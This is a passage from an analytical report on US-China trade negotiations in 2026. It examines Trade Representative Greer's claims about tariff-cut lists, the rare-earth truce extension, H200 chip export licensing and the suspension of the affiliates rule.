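The exemption is the best evidence for Greer's claim because it shows that the lists influenced an actual tariff decision during a serious dispute. The Chinese ministry attacked the proposed tariffs as unilateral and said they broke World Trade Organization rules, but its spokesman also acknowledged the exemption, saying "we noticed" it. That wording sounds more like a response to an American choice than to the fulfilment of an agreement.

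The exemption could still change before anything takes effect, because the tariffs are only a proposal and Greer's office is taking comments until 5 January 2027. The office can also keep Greer's word only on tariffs it controls. It does not control the national-security tariffs under Section 232, and no published commitment rules out a Section 232 tariff on kitchen appliances.

China has not faced the same test either. The ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures" in response to the new tariffs. If China retaliates, American farmers and medical device makers will learn whether it also spares the listed goods. Farm products would be the hardest to spare, because China has often targeted them in past disputes with the United States.

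### Whether it was progress

Greer told CNBC that "we've had progress" and spoke of what the negotiators had accomplished over the past few weeks. There had been modest progress since May, when the two governments had a total and a general idea of which goods to include. By the end of September they had named the goods and agreed how to monitor trade in them, and China had announced how far most of the tariffs would fall. The total was unchanged, and the tariff cuts had not taken effect.

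Economists who spoke to Chan and Leung were mostly positive about the plan but doubted it would have a large effect. Lynn Song, chief economist for Greater China at ING Bank, called it "a positive outcome for these affected products" and thought it could increase trade more than a smaller tariff cut would have. His praise depends on tariffs falling to MFN rates, a cut only China had announced. Prashant Bhayani of BNP Paribas Wealth Management expected the deal to matter more for American exports than for Chinese ones, because the United States sells much less to China than it buys. Jacob Cooke, who runs a marketing and technology company in Beijing, saw an opportunity for American brands of hair care, personal care products and infant formula, all of which are growing quickly in China.

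Chinese official media presented the result as more final than Greer's office did. China Daily described the cuts as agreed in the headline of *China, US agree to cut tariffs on $30b of goods* (2026), although the article explained that domestic procedures and further details were still to come. Two weeks later, the newspaper used the more cautious word "proposed" in *Proposed tariff cuts welcomed by US firms* (2026).

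By late November, Chinese state media had become more pessimistic. *US tariff plan targeting China, other economies risks offsetting trade negotiation gains* (Yin and Chu, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who feared that the excess-capacity tariffs would undo earlier progress and risk "reopening wounds that have yet to heal". The article appeared in the *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party and had good reason to attack an American tariff. But the experts have a point, because the planned cuts cover about a tenth of American imports from China, while the proposed tariffs would apply to most of the rest. If both take effect as planned, sheets and umbrellas will become cheaper to import, and many other Chinese goods will become more expensive.

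## Investment, rare earths and the extended tariff truce

Greer explained the plan for $30 billion of ordinary goods more fully than any other result of the summit. The American account also covered investment and rare earths, on which the two governments had agreed to little beyond further talks, and their two-month extension of the autumn 2025 tariff truce.

### A forum for investment disputes

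Trump and Xi agreed in May to create the Board of Investment along with the Board of Trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit describes it in one sentence as a "government-to-government forum for discussing investment-related issues". The document does not give the board money to invest or the power to approve deals.

Greer had tried to lower expectations for the board before the summit. He played down the idea in early April, according to Semafor, and about a week later told the outlet that the board was "not some big investment program" but a place to raise "discrete investment-related issues". On CBS after the summit, he compared it to "a firefighter". Skadden takes this to mean that the board would deal with disputes as they arise and would not screen investments.

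For example, a Chinese company that makes car parts in Ohio might find that its engineers cannot get visas, or an American bank in Shanghai might wait years for a licence. Either government could raise the case at the board before it grew into a wider quarrel. Such disputes can grow quickly, as one did in 2025 after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, which left carmakers short of simple chips. The problem was serious enough that the deal Trump and Xi made in Busan included a Chinese promise to let that trade resume, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* (2025).

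The board does not replace the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block the deal. If a Chinese company tried to buy an American maker of drone software, CFIUS would review the purchase and the board would have no vote. Greer said in April that the new forum would not affect CFIUS.

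The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on foreign investment said the government would use CFIUS to restrict Chinese investment in strategic sectors, such as technology and critical infrastructure.

Bessent has described a more ambitious role for the investment board. He told CNBC in May that it would help "decide upfront what are the nonstrategic, nonsensitive areas" where Chinese companies could invest, according to *Bessent discusses investment board, expanding US-China trade with Trump in Beijing* (2026). This would resemble the Board of Trade's lists, but for industries instead of goods. A Chinese company could then judge its chances before spending money on a bid. The list would be hard to keep stable, though, because officials' ideas of national and economic security have broadened in recent years, as Skadden warns importers.

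Some people in Beijing hope for far more. Henry Huiyao Wang, who runs a think tank there, said in April that "massive Chinese investment" could eventually benefit the United States, as Japanese investment did in the 1980s and 1990s (Semafor).

The September fact sheet is closer to Greer's description than to Bessent's. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews.com's *US China trade deal* (2026), the board will provide a structured channel for discussing investment opportunities and dealing with impediments. Discussing opportunities goes a little beyond handling problems as they arise, but the summary mentions no list of open industries and no first case for the board.

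Greer seems to have said little about investment in late September. The parts of his CNBC interview that Al-Monitor reported concern goods and chips, and his written statement of September 27 presented the tariff lists. His remarks from April and May, when the board existed in name only, are therefore the best evidence of his view of it.

### Two sets of Chinese controls

Rare earths were a more urgent problem for the American side. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In *As Trump meets Xi, China still holds the upper hand* (2026), Trapnell recalls that Beijing's 2025 export restrictions disrupted American manufacturers such as Ford.

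China introduced two sets of controls that year, and the truce suspended only the later one.

| | Controls of April 2025 | Controls of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Seven, including dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and scandium | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium |
| Other coverage | Magnets that contain the listed elements | Some processing technology and equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths |
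| Position in early December 2026 | In force, with a licence for each case | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore helps some American companies much more than others. A company that buys erbium for fibre-optic equipment benefits because its supplier would otherwise need a licence. But companies that need terbium for magnets, or yttrium for the heat-resistant coatings in jet engines, depend on Chinese licensing officials whether or not the truce continues.

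The Busan deal was supposed to ease the April controls as well. China promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. A general licence lets an exporter ship repeatedly without applying each time. According to Fortune (2025), these licences were the basis for the White House's claim that the existing controls would disappear. More than a year later, exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven elements, according to Global Rift.

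### From a promise to further talks

By May 2026 the White House was announcing a more modest promise, that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The promise also covered U.S. concerns about China's limits on selling equipment and technology for producing and processing rare earths. Other countries want that equipment so they can refine more of their own supply, which gives China a reason to be slow to sell it.

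None of the four minerals is among the five elements whose controls the truce suspended, so keeping the truce in place would not have been enough to solve the shortages the White House had named. China also had to approve more licences, or approve them faster.

Greer told the Senate Finance Committee on 22 July that critical minerals were arriving from China more slowly than the United States wanted, and that "it's not as much as we would want". He said American and Chinese officials were in regular contact about speeding up export applications. *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (Seth, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Washington had "substantial leverage" to make China comply, with some of its trade tools in effect and others suspended.

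The September summit did not resolve the shortages. According to ChinaTechNews.com's summary, the White House said the two sides would keep discussing them, with the aim of restoring shipments to appropriate levels. This was weaker than its announcements in 2025 and May. In October, Fulco concluded in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that the presidents had made no headway on China's mineral restrictions, and the White House's wording gives little reason to disagree.

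Neither the May nor the September commitment on minerals included a quantity. By contrast, China promised to buy 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year, so anyone with customs data can check whether it has kept that promise. "Appropriate levels" of yttrium could mean the level before April 2025, the level American companies say they need now, or whatever the Chinese ministry considers reasonable. The gap is odd in a policy of managed trade, since American negotiators obtained a figure for soybeans, which have other buyers, but not for minerals that American factories struggle to get outside China.

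Greer told the senators that the most important response was to produce more at home and "get away from that dependency". That will take years. Trapnell describes a US Geological Survey report, published in November, that projects American production capacity through 2030 for eight minerals, none of them rare earths. Capacity is projected to grow for antimony, graphite and tungsten, but the United States still imports more than half of what it uses of each of the eight, and China has about 70 per cent of the world's capacity for natural graphite and for tungsten.

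### What the truce suspended

The terms of the autumn 2025 truce, as listed by Fox Business, covered much more than minerals. Besides suspending the October controls, China suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had imposed since March, including those on American soybeans, pork, corn and dairy products. It also agreed to end investigations of American chip companies, lift sanctions connected with a shipbuilding dispute, and curb exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

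The United States cut its fentanyl tariff on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. It also agreed that until 10 November 2026 it would keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended, continue some exemptions from the older Section 301 duties and hold back a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. It paused planned measures against Chinese shipbuilding for about the same period.

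The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling weakened the US position in this bargain. It removed the legal basis for the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs, so Washington can no longer bring back the suspended tariffs by letting the truce expire. China's export controls would still return unless Beijing extended their suspension again.

Both governments still use the old tariff level as a reference point. After the Beijing summit, China said it hoped the United States would keep its promise to limit tariffs to the level set in Kuala Lumpur. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) cites an analysis for Congress that put the average tariff then at 39 per cent. According to Skadden, Greer has emphasised that the United States can raise its tariffs back to that level. China Briefing even believed, in *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), that the two sides had agreed on how to handle the restoration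 of the tariffs that the Court had struck down.

Greer's office has been using new Section 301 duties to replace the two emergency tariffs that the Court struck down. Wang and Overholt note in *China-US Summit Diplomacy Advances Despite Growing Technology Friction* that Beijing chose not to retaliate with tariffs of its own when the forced-labour duty took effect on Chinese goods at 12.5 per cent. With the proposed excess-capacity tariffs, the new duties on most Chinese goods could reach the same total as the emergency tariffs. Washington can therefore argue that it is restoring the terms of the truce rather than breaking them, although the Chinese ministry's angry response in November suggests that Beijing disagrees.

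### Why the extension was so short

In May neither government would say whether the truce would continue past 10 November, though China said extending it would benefit both countries (NPR). Greer confirmed the extension that Bessent had announced on 25 September and described it as temporary, while talks continued on a broader trade agreement (Law360, *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*).

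Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that the two governments formalised the extension on 9 November, a day before the truce would have lapsed. China's commerce ministry announced the mineral part in a short statement that did not explain the extension's length, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

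The extension may have been short because both sides were cautious. In September the negotiators had a list of goods but no tariff cuts in force, and Greer's office had not finished its investigation of excess capacity. Neither side knew what the other's measures would look like by the spring. A short extension kept the truce in place through the presidents' next meetings, in Shenzhen and Miami, where they could agree to a longer one. It also committed neither side to much if relations got worse.

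Greer later gave a different explanation in a Bloomberg Television interview on 20 November. He said the two countries had previously agreed to two six-month extensions, which would have carried the truce to November 2027, but settled on two months after the September meeting because of concerns about compliance. A longer extension would be possible if Washington saw progress, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). On this account, the short extension puts pressure on China, which has to show better results on rare earths each time it wants another extension.

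Greer's explanation is consistent with his complaint to the Senate in July, but he gave it eight weeks after the summit and had an interest in presenting a short truce as an American choice. Global Rift calls the extension "a reminder of who holds the switch" and treats its two-month length as a sign of Chinese leverage.

The truce's expiry date seems to give the United States little leverage. If Washington refused to extend the truce because too few rare earths were arriving, China could bring back the October controls, which would require exporters to get licences for five more elements and make the shortage worse. A threat to end the truce is therefore hard to believe unless the United States can also threaten something that hurts China more.

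New tariffs could serve that purpose. The comment period on the excess-capacity proposal closes five days before the truce ends, so Chinese negotiators will have to discuss an extension while Greer is deciding whether to impose those tariffs, and at what rate. The timing may be a coincidence, and the legal case for the tariffs is unrelated to rare earths.

China can apply pressure more quietly by approving licences slowly. With no agreed quantity, the ministry can let shipments fall without openly breaking a promise, then speed them up when it wants something. Short extensions suit this approach but are harder on companies. An American manufacturer that wants a year's supply of erbium cannot know in December whether its supplier will need a licence by mid-January.

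### Greer's condition for a longer truce

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 November. Two days later Greer said that they had not agreed to extend the truce past 10 January. He said much of the decision was "contingent on do we get the rare earths" in the volume and at the pace the United States needed. But he was fairly optimistic, and predicted that shipments would rise and that both sides would create the conditions for an extension. Greer said that Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests for licences, and that China had raised Taiwan at the meeting, as it usually does, but had not linked it to rare earths.

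Greer's complaint was narrow. He said China was meeting its current soybean commitments, although Trump had asked it to buy more. EconoTimes gives no figure for the rare-earth shipments that would satisfy him, so the American side is free to decide in January whether China has met the condition. If Trump wants an extension for other reasons, Greer could use a small improvement in deliveries to justify one.

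Greer also described the $30 billion tariff plan as further along than Chinese officials did. He said that the United States had completed about half of its reductions, that China had not fully reduced its tariffs either, and that he expected both to finish by the end of the year. Six days later, the Chinese commerce ministry was still urging Washington to hurry. Greer may have meant that his office had finished about half of the legal work, since the ministry's appeal would be hard to explain if importers were already paying lower rates.

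On 1 December, Global Rift still gave 10 January as the end date for the suspension of the October controls. Trump and Xi would have one more chance to discuss an extension in person before then, at the G20 summit in Miami.

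## What Greer said about AI chips and export controls

Greer wanted concessions from China in the talks over tariffs and rare earths, but China has often pressed the US for easier access to AI chips, because American companies design the most advanced ones. On CNBC on 25 September, Greer called these chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and the way to stay ahead "in the race for superintelligence, or AI". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human abilities. He said conversations about the chips were "not really happening in these negotiations".

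### The wording of the statement

In the text that Al-Monitor carried, Reuters cut words from this passage after "those conversations" and added "are" in brackets. The Straits Times updated its copy almost two hours after first publishing it, but the words were still missing. Greer may have specified in them which conversations he meant, which could have been about new licences, looser rules or one particular chip.

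"Not really" is also weaker than "not". People often use it as a polite no, but it can mean that a subject came up without leading to anything. Greer himself distinguished between raising a subject and negotiating it in April, when Semafor asked whether export controls were on the table for the Beijing summit. He said no, because they are national security decisions for the American government, but added, "The Chinese always raise these things." Chinese officials may have raised them again in September without getting a negotiation.

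Reuters paraphrased Greer as referring to "a small amount of high quality US-made chips requiring licenses", which could mean a few models or a few units. A few models seems more likely, since Greer went on to call them crown jewels. That description suits Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, better than the older H200. Both need a licence for sale to China, but the United States has been willing to sell the H200 there since January. Greer may not have meant the H200. He did not mention chipmaking machines, which are another long-running dispute.

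"These negotiations" presumably meant the economic talks that Greer and Bessent held with He Lifeng. Mueller reported that those talks also covered the planned AI dialogue, so Greer was denying only that the negotiators were bargaining over certain AI hardware.

### How a chip sale to China gets a licence

If a Chinese internet company wants 10,000 H200s for a data centre near Shanghai, Nvidia, as the exporter, has to apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence. Until January 2026 the bureau reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would refuse unless Nvidia persuaded them otherwise.

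Trump changed the policy on 8 December 2025, announcing that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and of the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new licensing policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now judge each qualifying application on its merits and can still refuse it.

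The chip has to qualify first. It must already be on sale in the United States and stay below two technical limits:

- Its total processing performance must be less than 21,000. This score multiplies the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data to and from its memory, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

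An H200 passes both tests. By Nvidia's specifications, it does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. A B200 scores about 36,000 and fails, so an application to sell one to China still faces the presumption of denial.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so to qualify, the 10,000 H200s would have to pass through the United States on their way to Shanghai. There, an American laboratory can test them and the government can collect its fee. If the same Chinese company wanted the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, its application would still face the presumption of denial.

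Nvidia then has to certify that the United States has enough H200s, that the sale will not delay American orders, and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Its total H200 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

The sale must also not violate the existing rules on military and other prohibited users. The buyer must screen its data centre customers, because someone can train a model on a rented H200 over the internet without owning one. Nvidia must list any remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies are based in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

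Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm that a sample of the chips performs as described. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in the sale. The Commerce Department and other agencies then decide based on the whole application. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release (2026), arguing that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued that a ban deprives American companies of a huge market and speeds up China's efforts to replace them. The case against selling is that computing power limits how advanced a model Chinese developers can train on their own. Selling H200s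 to Chinese companies relaxes that limit, even if it also keeps those companies dependent on Nvidia.

### Why few H200s had reached China by September

By mid-May, about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had US permission to buy H200 chips, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any (Hunnicutt, 2026). Shortly before Xi's visit, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that each approved company could buy up to 75,000.

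If there were exactly ten buyers, they could have ordered a total of 750,000 chips. Under the cap, Nvidia could have delivered them all only if it had shipped at least 1.5 million H200s to American customers. The cap might eventually have limited sales, but they never came close to it.

The main obstacle was in China, because an American export licence allows Nvidia to sell the chips but does not require the Chinese government to let them in. investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026) noted in January that China had signalled it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). In September, Chinese customs was still blocking the chips Washington had licensed,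 Stan reported.

The sources disagree slightly on whether any H200 chips reached China. Stan cites an American trade official who said in July that very few had shipped to China and Hong Kong. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) cites Nvidia as reporting that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. That wording suggests that there were some sales, possibly of more than a handful of chips, because Nvidia's data-centre business takes in tens of billions of dollars a quarter and even half of 1 per cent would be a substantial sum. It is therefore safer to say that few chips got through after May than that none did.

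Nvidia has said that the licences drew little interest. That low interest is hard to separate from the Chinese government's discouragement, since Chinese companies have little reason to order chips that customs will stop. American conditions may also have put off some buyers. The fee makes the chips less attractive, and cloud companies may not want to give the US government a list of their customers.

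Chinese demand for American computing power continues, however. Roll Call reports that advanced chips have reached China through third countries despite the controls, and that the administration has tried to stop this trade in B200 chips. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described how a company can also get around the controls by leasing a data centre and then leasing access through other companies until it reaches an adversary. He called enforcement "a bit of whack-a-mole". Chinese developers who use these routes presumably still need American chips, so official discouragement explains the weak H200 sales better than a lack of need does.

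### What Greer and Trump said after the Beijing summit

Greer had said much the same about the May summit. On 15 May, the day after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, he told Bloomberg TV that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion at the bilateral meeting", then added, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." The second statement rules out even a minor discussion, which the first did not, and is a much firmer denial than his "not really" in September.

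The denial applied to one meeting. Reuters also quoted Greer as saying "15 to 17" American chief executives present had spoken about their companies' issues. Huang had joined the trip after a last-minute invitation, and Nvidia's main issue in China was selling its chips. If he was one of the executives who spoke, H200s could have come up in front of both presidents without the governments discussing the controls.

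Trump told reporters on Air Force One after the summit that, on AI and chips, the two sides had discussed very little beyond working together on shared AI safety standards, according to a paraphrase in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. This is compatible with Greer's statement but less precise, since "very little" does not exclude a brief exchange about chips. Trump also said he had raised cyberattacks with Xi. CSIS quotes him as saying that Xi "talked about attacks that we did in China" and adding, "what they do, we do too."

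Trump reported an awkward exchange about American hacking, so he might also have mentioned a serious argument over chips if there had been one. This is weak evidence, because he does not report every conversation. The official summaries are slightly stronger evidence. According to CSIS, neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the technology rivalry, and China had an obvious reason to publicise any complaint Xi made about American controls.

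The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* dates the H200 licences to shortly after Trump met Xi. Roll Call dates them only to May, and Hunnicutt's report of 15 May treats them as already granted. If The Next Web has the order right, the United States eased Chinese companies' access to AI chips within hours of a summit at which, by Greer's account, nobody talked about the controls. That timing and Greer's account could still both be right, because Washington could have planned the licences as a gesture and announced them without asking for anything in return.

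Greer told Bloomberg that it would be a "sovereign decision" for China whether to allow H200 imports. The Commerce Department had already done its part, so he could fairly say the next step was up to Beijing.

### Pressure from Congress before Xi's visit

Senate Democrats used Xi's arrival in Washington on 23 September to demand tighter controls. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said Trump "must draw a hard line" and could act that day to keep advanced AI hardware and software from China. He accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks in which technology executives had a say. She said Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit. Huang was expected at the state dinner the next evening, along with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Apple's Tim Cook.

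The senators were campaigning for two bills that also had Republican support, according to Roll Call. One, from Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to tell the government if a chip went somewhere it should not. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March.

The other bill, led by the Republican Pete Ricketts, would require the Commerce and State departments to work with allied countries to keep manufacturing equipment from chipmakers in adversarial nations. If an ally did not adopt its own controls, its companies would be subject to American ones. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch company that makes some of the most important equipment.

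Republican leaders had agreed to add both measures to the annual defence bill, which would not advance until after the November elections. Industry groups were trying to get the measures removed. A group led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, argued in a letter about Cotton's bill that even the impression of greater government control over American technology was harmful. Foreign customers might be reluctant to buy a chip that could report its location to Washington.

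White House spokesman Kush Desai rejected the criticism, saying that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas. He claimed that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Nvidia could sell some chips in China under Biden, but Desai's claim is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which made H200 sales easier, even if the administration has tightened other controls.

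Schumer's accusation was also only partly fair. The H200 policy loosened the controls, but it came with a fee for the US government rather than a known concession from China. Lutnick called the policy an "olive branch". Schumer had a stronger case about the summer of 2025, when American officials used chip controls as a bargaining tool.

### Whether Washington refused to bargain

American refusal to bargain is the most convincing explanation for why the September talks did not cover the B200 and other top chips. It is much less convincing for older chips, because the administration had offered them to China before.

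Greer's public position has been fairly consistent. In June 2025, after talks with China in London, he said the United States had made no concessions on AI (Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*). The same month, Lutnick said that giving China the most advanced chips was "never on the table". Lutnick also recalled Bessent joking to the Chinese negotiators that if they wanted no export controls, they could send over their hypersonic missiles and quantum computers (Bloomberg Law's *China Having Advanced Chips ‘Never on The Table,’ Lutnick Says* (2025)).

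But the administration was bargaining over other chips at the time. Export Compliance Daily's *US offers to lift some chip controls* (2025) reported that Washington was ready to ease some chip controls if China eased its restrictions on rare earths. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that day's meeting was meant to get Bessent, Lutnick and Greer handshakes on the deal. In July 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that chip sales to China had been part of the agreement on rare-earth magnets, according to investingLive.

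Greer said in April 2026 that export controls are "something that we decide as a government." That describes who has the legal authority, but not how the administration has always used it. A government can decide on its own to ease a control and still expect something in exchange.

The chips that the US refuses to sell China also change as better ones come out. Lutnick has said he wants to stay one step ahead of what China can build so that Chinese companies keep buying American chips. Under that approach, a chip that is off limits this year can become acceptable to export once Nvidia has a better one to sell at home. This happened with the H200 in December 2025, and Trump still held in November 2026 that China should get "only older chips" (AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026)).

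Three weeks before the summit, a reporter asked Lutnick whether Trump and Xi might discuss easing the controls further, and he replied, "I don't think so." Trump had offered the H200 and the Chinese "haven't really taken it up", he said, so "we're just gonna let it go" (IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026)). Lutnick thought another concession would achieve nothing, which was a more practical objection than Greer's talk of crown jewels, which suggested that the chips were too valuable to discuss.

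Congress gave the administration another reason to avoid the subject. A chip deal that week would have confirmed Schumer's accusation while Xi was still in Washington, and could have made Republicans more determined to keep the two bills in the defence legislation.

### Whether Beijing had stopped asking

China pressed for looser controls in the summer of 2025 as part of a broader trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). By May 2026, Beijing no longer treated relief from the controls as a top priority, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also attributed the absence of chips from the summit partly to Beijing's reduced urgency.

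Trivium argues that the controls help the Chinese government develop domestic chips, which it already wants to do. If Alibaba cannot buy Nvidia's chips, it has to use Chinese ones, even if they are worse, and its orders give Chinese designers money and experience to improve the next generation. Unlimited H200 imports would take away some of those orders. Trivium therefore argues that Chinese officials can tolerate the existing controls for a while, as long as Washington does not suddenly tighten them.

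Trivium based its analysis on Greer's own statement that the two sides had not discussed chip controls, so it explains why China might not have raised them but does not independently confirm that it didn't. The behaviour of Chinese customs is stronger evidence because it does not depend on Greer. A government that blocks H200s at the border is unlikely to bargain for more of them.

Greer's remark in April that the Chinese "always" raise export controls suggests otherwise. So do Beijing's attacks in the days before the May summit on the MATCH Act, a House bill similar to Ricketts's. The Next Web reported that a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "malicious blocking and suppression".

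The two kinds of evidence are consistent if Beijing cares more about making chips than about buying them. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need. Even in 2025, according to Semafor, China's complaint was that American controls hindered Chinese companies' production of AI chips. One critic in Washington warned that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", two of China's main chip companies. Beijing could therefore have lost interest in the H200 but still wanted relief for chip production. If so, Chinese restraint explains why the H200 was missing from the September talks, but not why any other controls would have been missing.

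### Whether the decisions lay elsewhere

Trade negotiators may also have left chips alone because others decide on the sales. Greer cannot issue an export licence, and at Harvard in December he described his office's work as negotiating, monitoring and enforcing trade agreements (Furman 2026, *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*). Selling an H200 does not require a trade agreement. The Commerce Department and other agencies review the application, a Chinese company decides whether to order, and the Chinese government decides whether to let the chips in.

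The H200's history supports this view. Trump announced the change in December, the Commerce Department wrote the rule in January, and the licences followed in May, all without a published agreement with China on chips. After that, Greer had little to offer on the H200 even if He Lifeng had asked. China did not need anything from him, because it could have let the chips through customs at any time.

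But the division of labour between departments explains Greer's caution about chips better than it explains why the presidents would have avoided the subject. Trump can tell the Commerce Department to change its policy, as he did in December 2025. The magnets agreement that summer shows that negotiators can include chip sales in a deal when the president wants them to, even though the Commerce Department handles the licences.

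## Whether export controls were really outside the bargaining

Greer's statement on CNBC was about advanced AI chips, but American export controls cover thousands of other products. The truce that the two governments extended in September had already suspended one of these controls for almost a year. Even if Greer was right that nobody bargained over advanced AI chips, he could still be wrong to suggest, as he did in April, that Washington keeps export controls in general out of its trade talks.

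### The affiliates rule

The Commerce Department keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell listed companies goods that other buyers can often get without one, and officials usually refuse to grant it. Until the autumn of 2025, the restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so the company could try to buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list.

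The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025 to close this gap. Under the rule, any company at least 50 per cent owned by blacklisted companies faces the same restrictions as its owners. Suppose a blacklisted Chinese electronics group owns 60 per cent of a company that makes factory sensors. Before the rule, an American supplier could sell the sensor maker ordinary test equipment without a licence, but under the rule it would need the same licence as for a sale to the parent. The supplier would also have to find out who owned each of its Chinese customers, which is hard when the shares pass through several holding companies.

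Nine days after the affiliates rule came out, China announced its October controls on rare earths. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. Three weeks later in Busan, each side agreed to suspend its new controls. Fox Business lists the delay of the affiliates rule, along with the tariff cuts, among the things the United States agreed to "in return" for China's commitments.

The September extension prolonged this suspension too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, keeps the rule on hold through 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason and does not mention China or the trade talks, but the truce ends on the same day. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, counts the suspension among the steps Washington took after the two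 sides agreed in September to extend their wider arrangement. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats it as part of the truce.

China extended the suspension of its own controls for the same two months.

| Export control | Announced | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | September 2025 | Sales to companies that blacklisted companies own by half or more |
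| Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Exports of five more rare earths and some related technology |
| Chinese controls on 16 American entities | April 2025 | Sales to them of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses |

China's commerce ministry said it had extended the last of these suspensions to carry out the consensus from the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Greer attended those talks from 20 to 23 September, just before the summit (Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026)). So the negotiations that he said had left out advanced chips did deal with export controls on both sides.

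None of this contradicts what Greer said about chips. A Chinese company needs a licence to buy an H200 no matter who owns the company, so suspending the affiliates rule did not make any AI chips easier to get.

Greer could also argue that the two governments had only de-escalated a dispute. The rule was about six weeks old when the bureau suspended it, and the suspension returned American policy to what it had been that September. But the bureau had decided that these subsidiaries were a security risk, and a trade deal has let them buy American goods for more than a year. This is clear evidence against the broader claim that export controls are not open to bargaining in trade talks.

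Greer has since tied the rule to trade, perhaps unintentionally. On 20 November he said that a longer truce depended largely on whether China shipped enough rare earths. If the truce ends in January because China has not shipped enough, the affiliates rule will take effect again unless the bureau separately extends the suspension. Washington can therefore threaten China with the rule as well as with new tariffs, and the threat is probably serious for China's large industrial groups, which have many subsidiaries.

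### An unexplained reference to technology licensing

According to the summary under the headline of Al Jazeera's 25 September report, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), the two governments would continue discussing "AI, technology transfer licensing". This sounds like a negotiation over export controls, which would be awkward for Greer.

The article never returns to the phrase in its summary line. It mentions licences only once, when it reports Greer's remark that the talks did not cover high-quality American chips that need them. An editor may have shortened that passage for the summary and dropped the "not". The phrase could also refer to China's limits on exporting rare-earth processing technology, which the White House had complained about in May, but the article does not mention those. Without an explanation, the line is not evidence that export controls were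 or were not part of the bargaining.

### The November rule on data centres abroad

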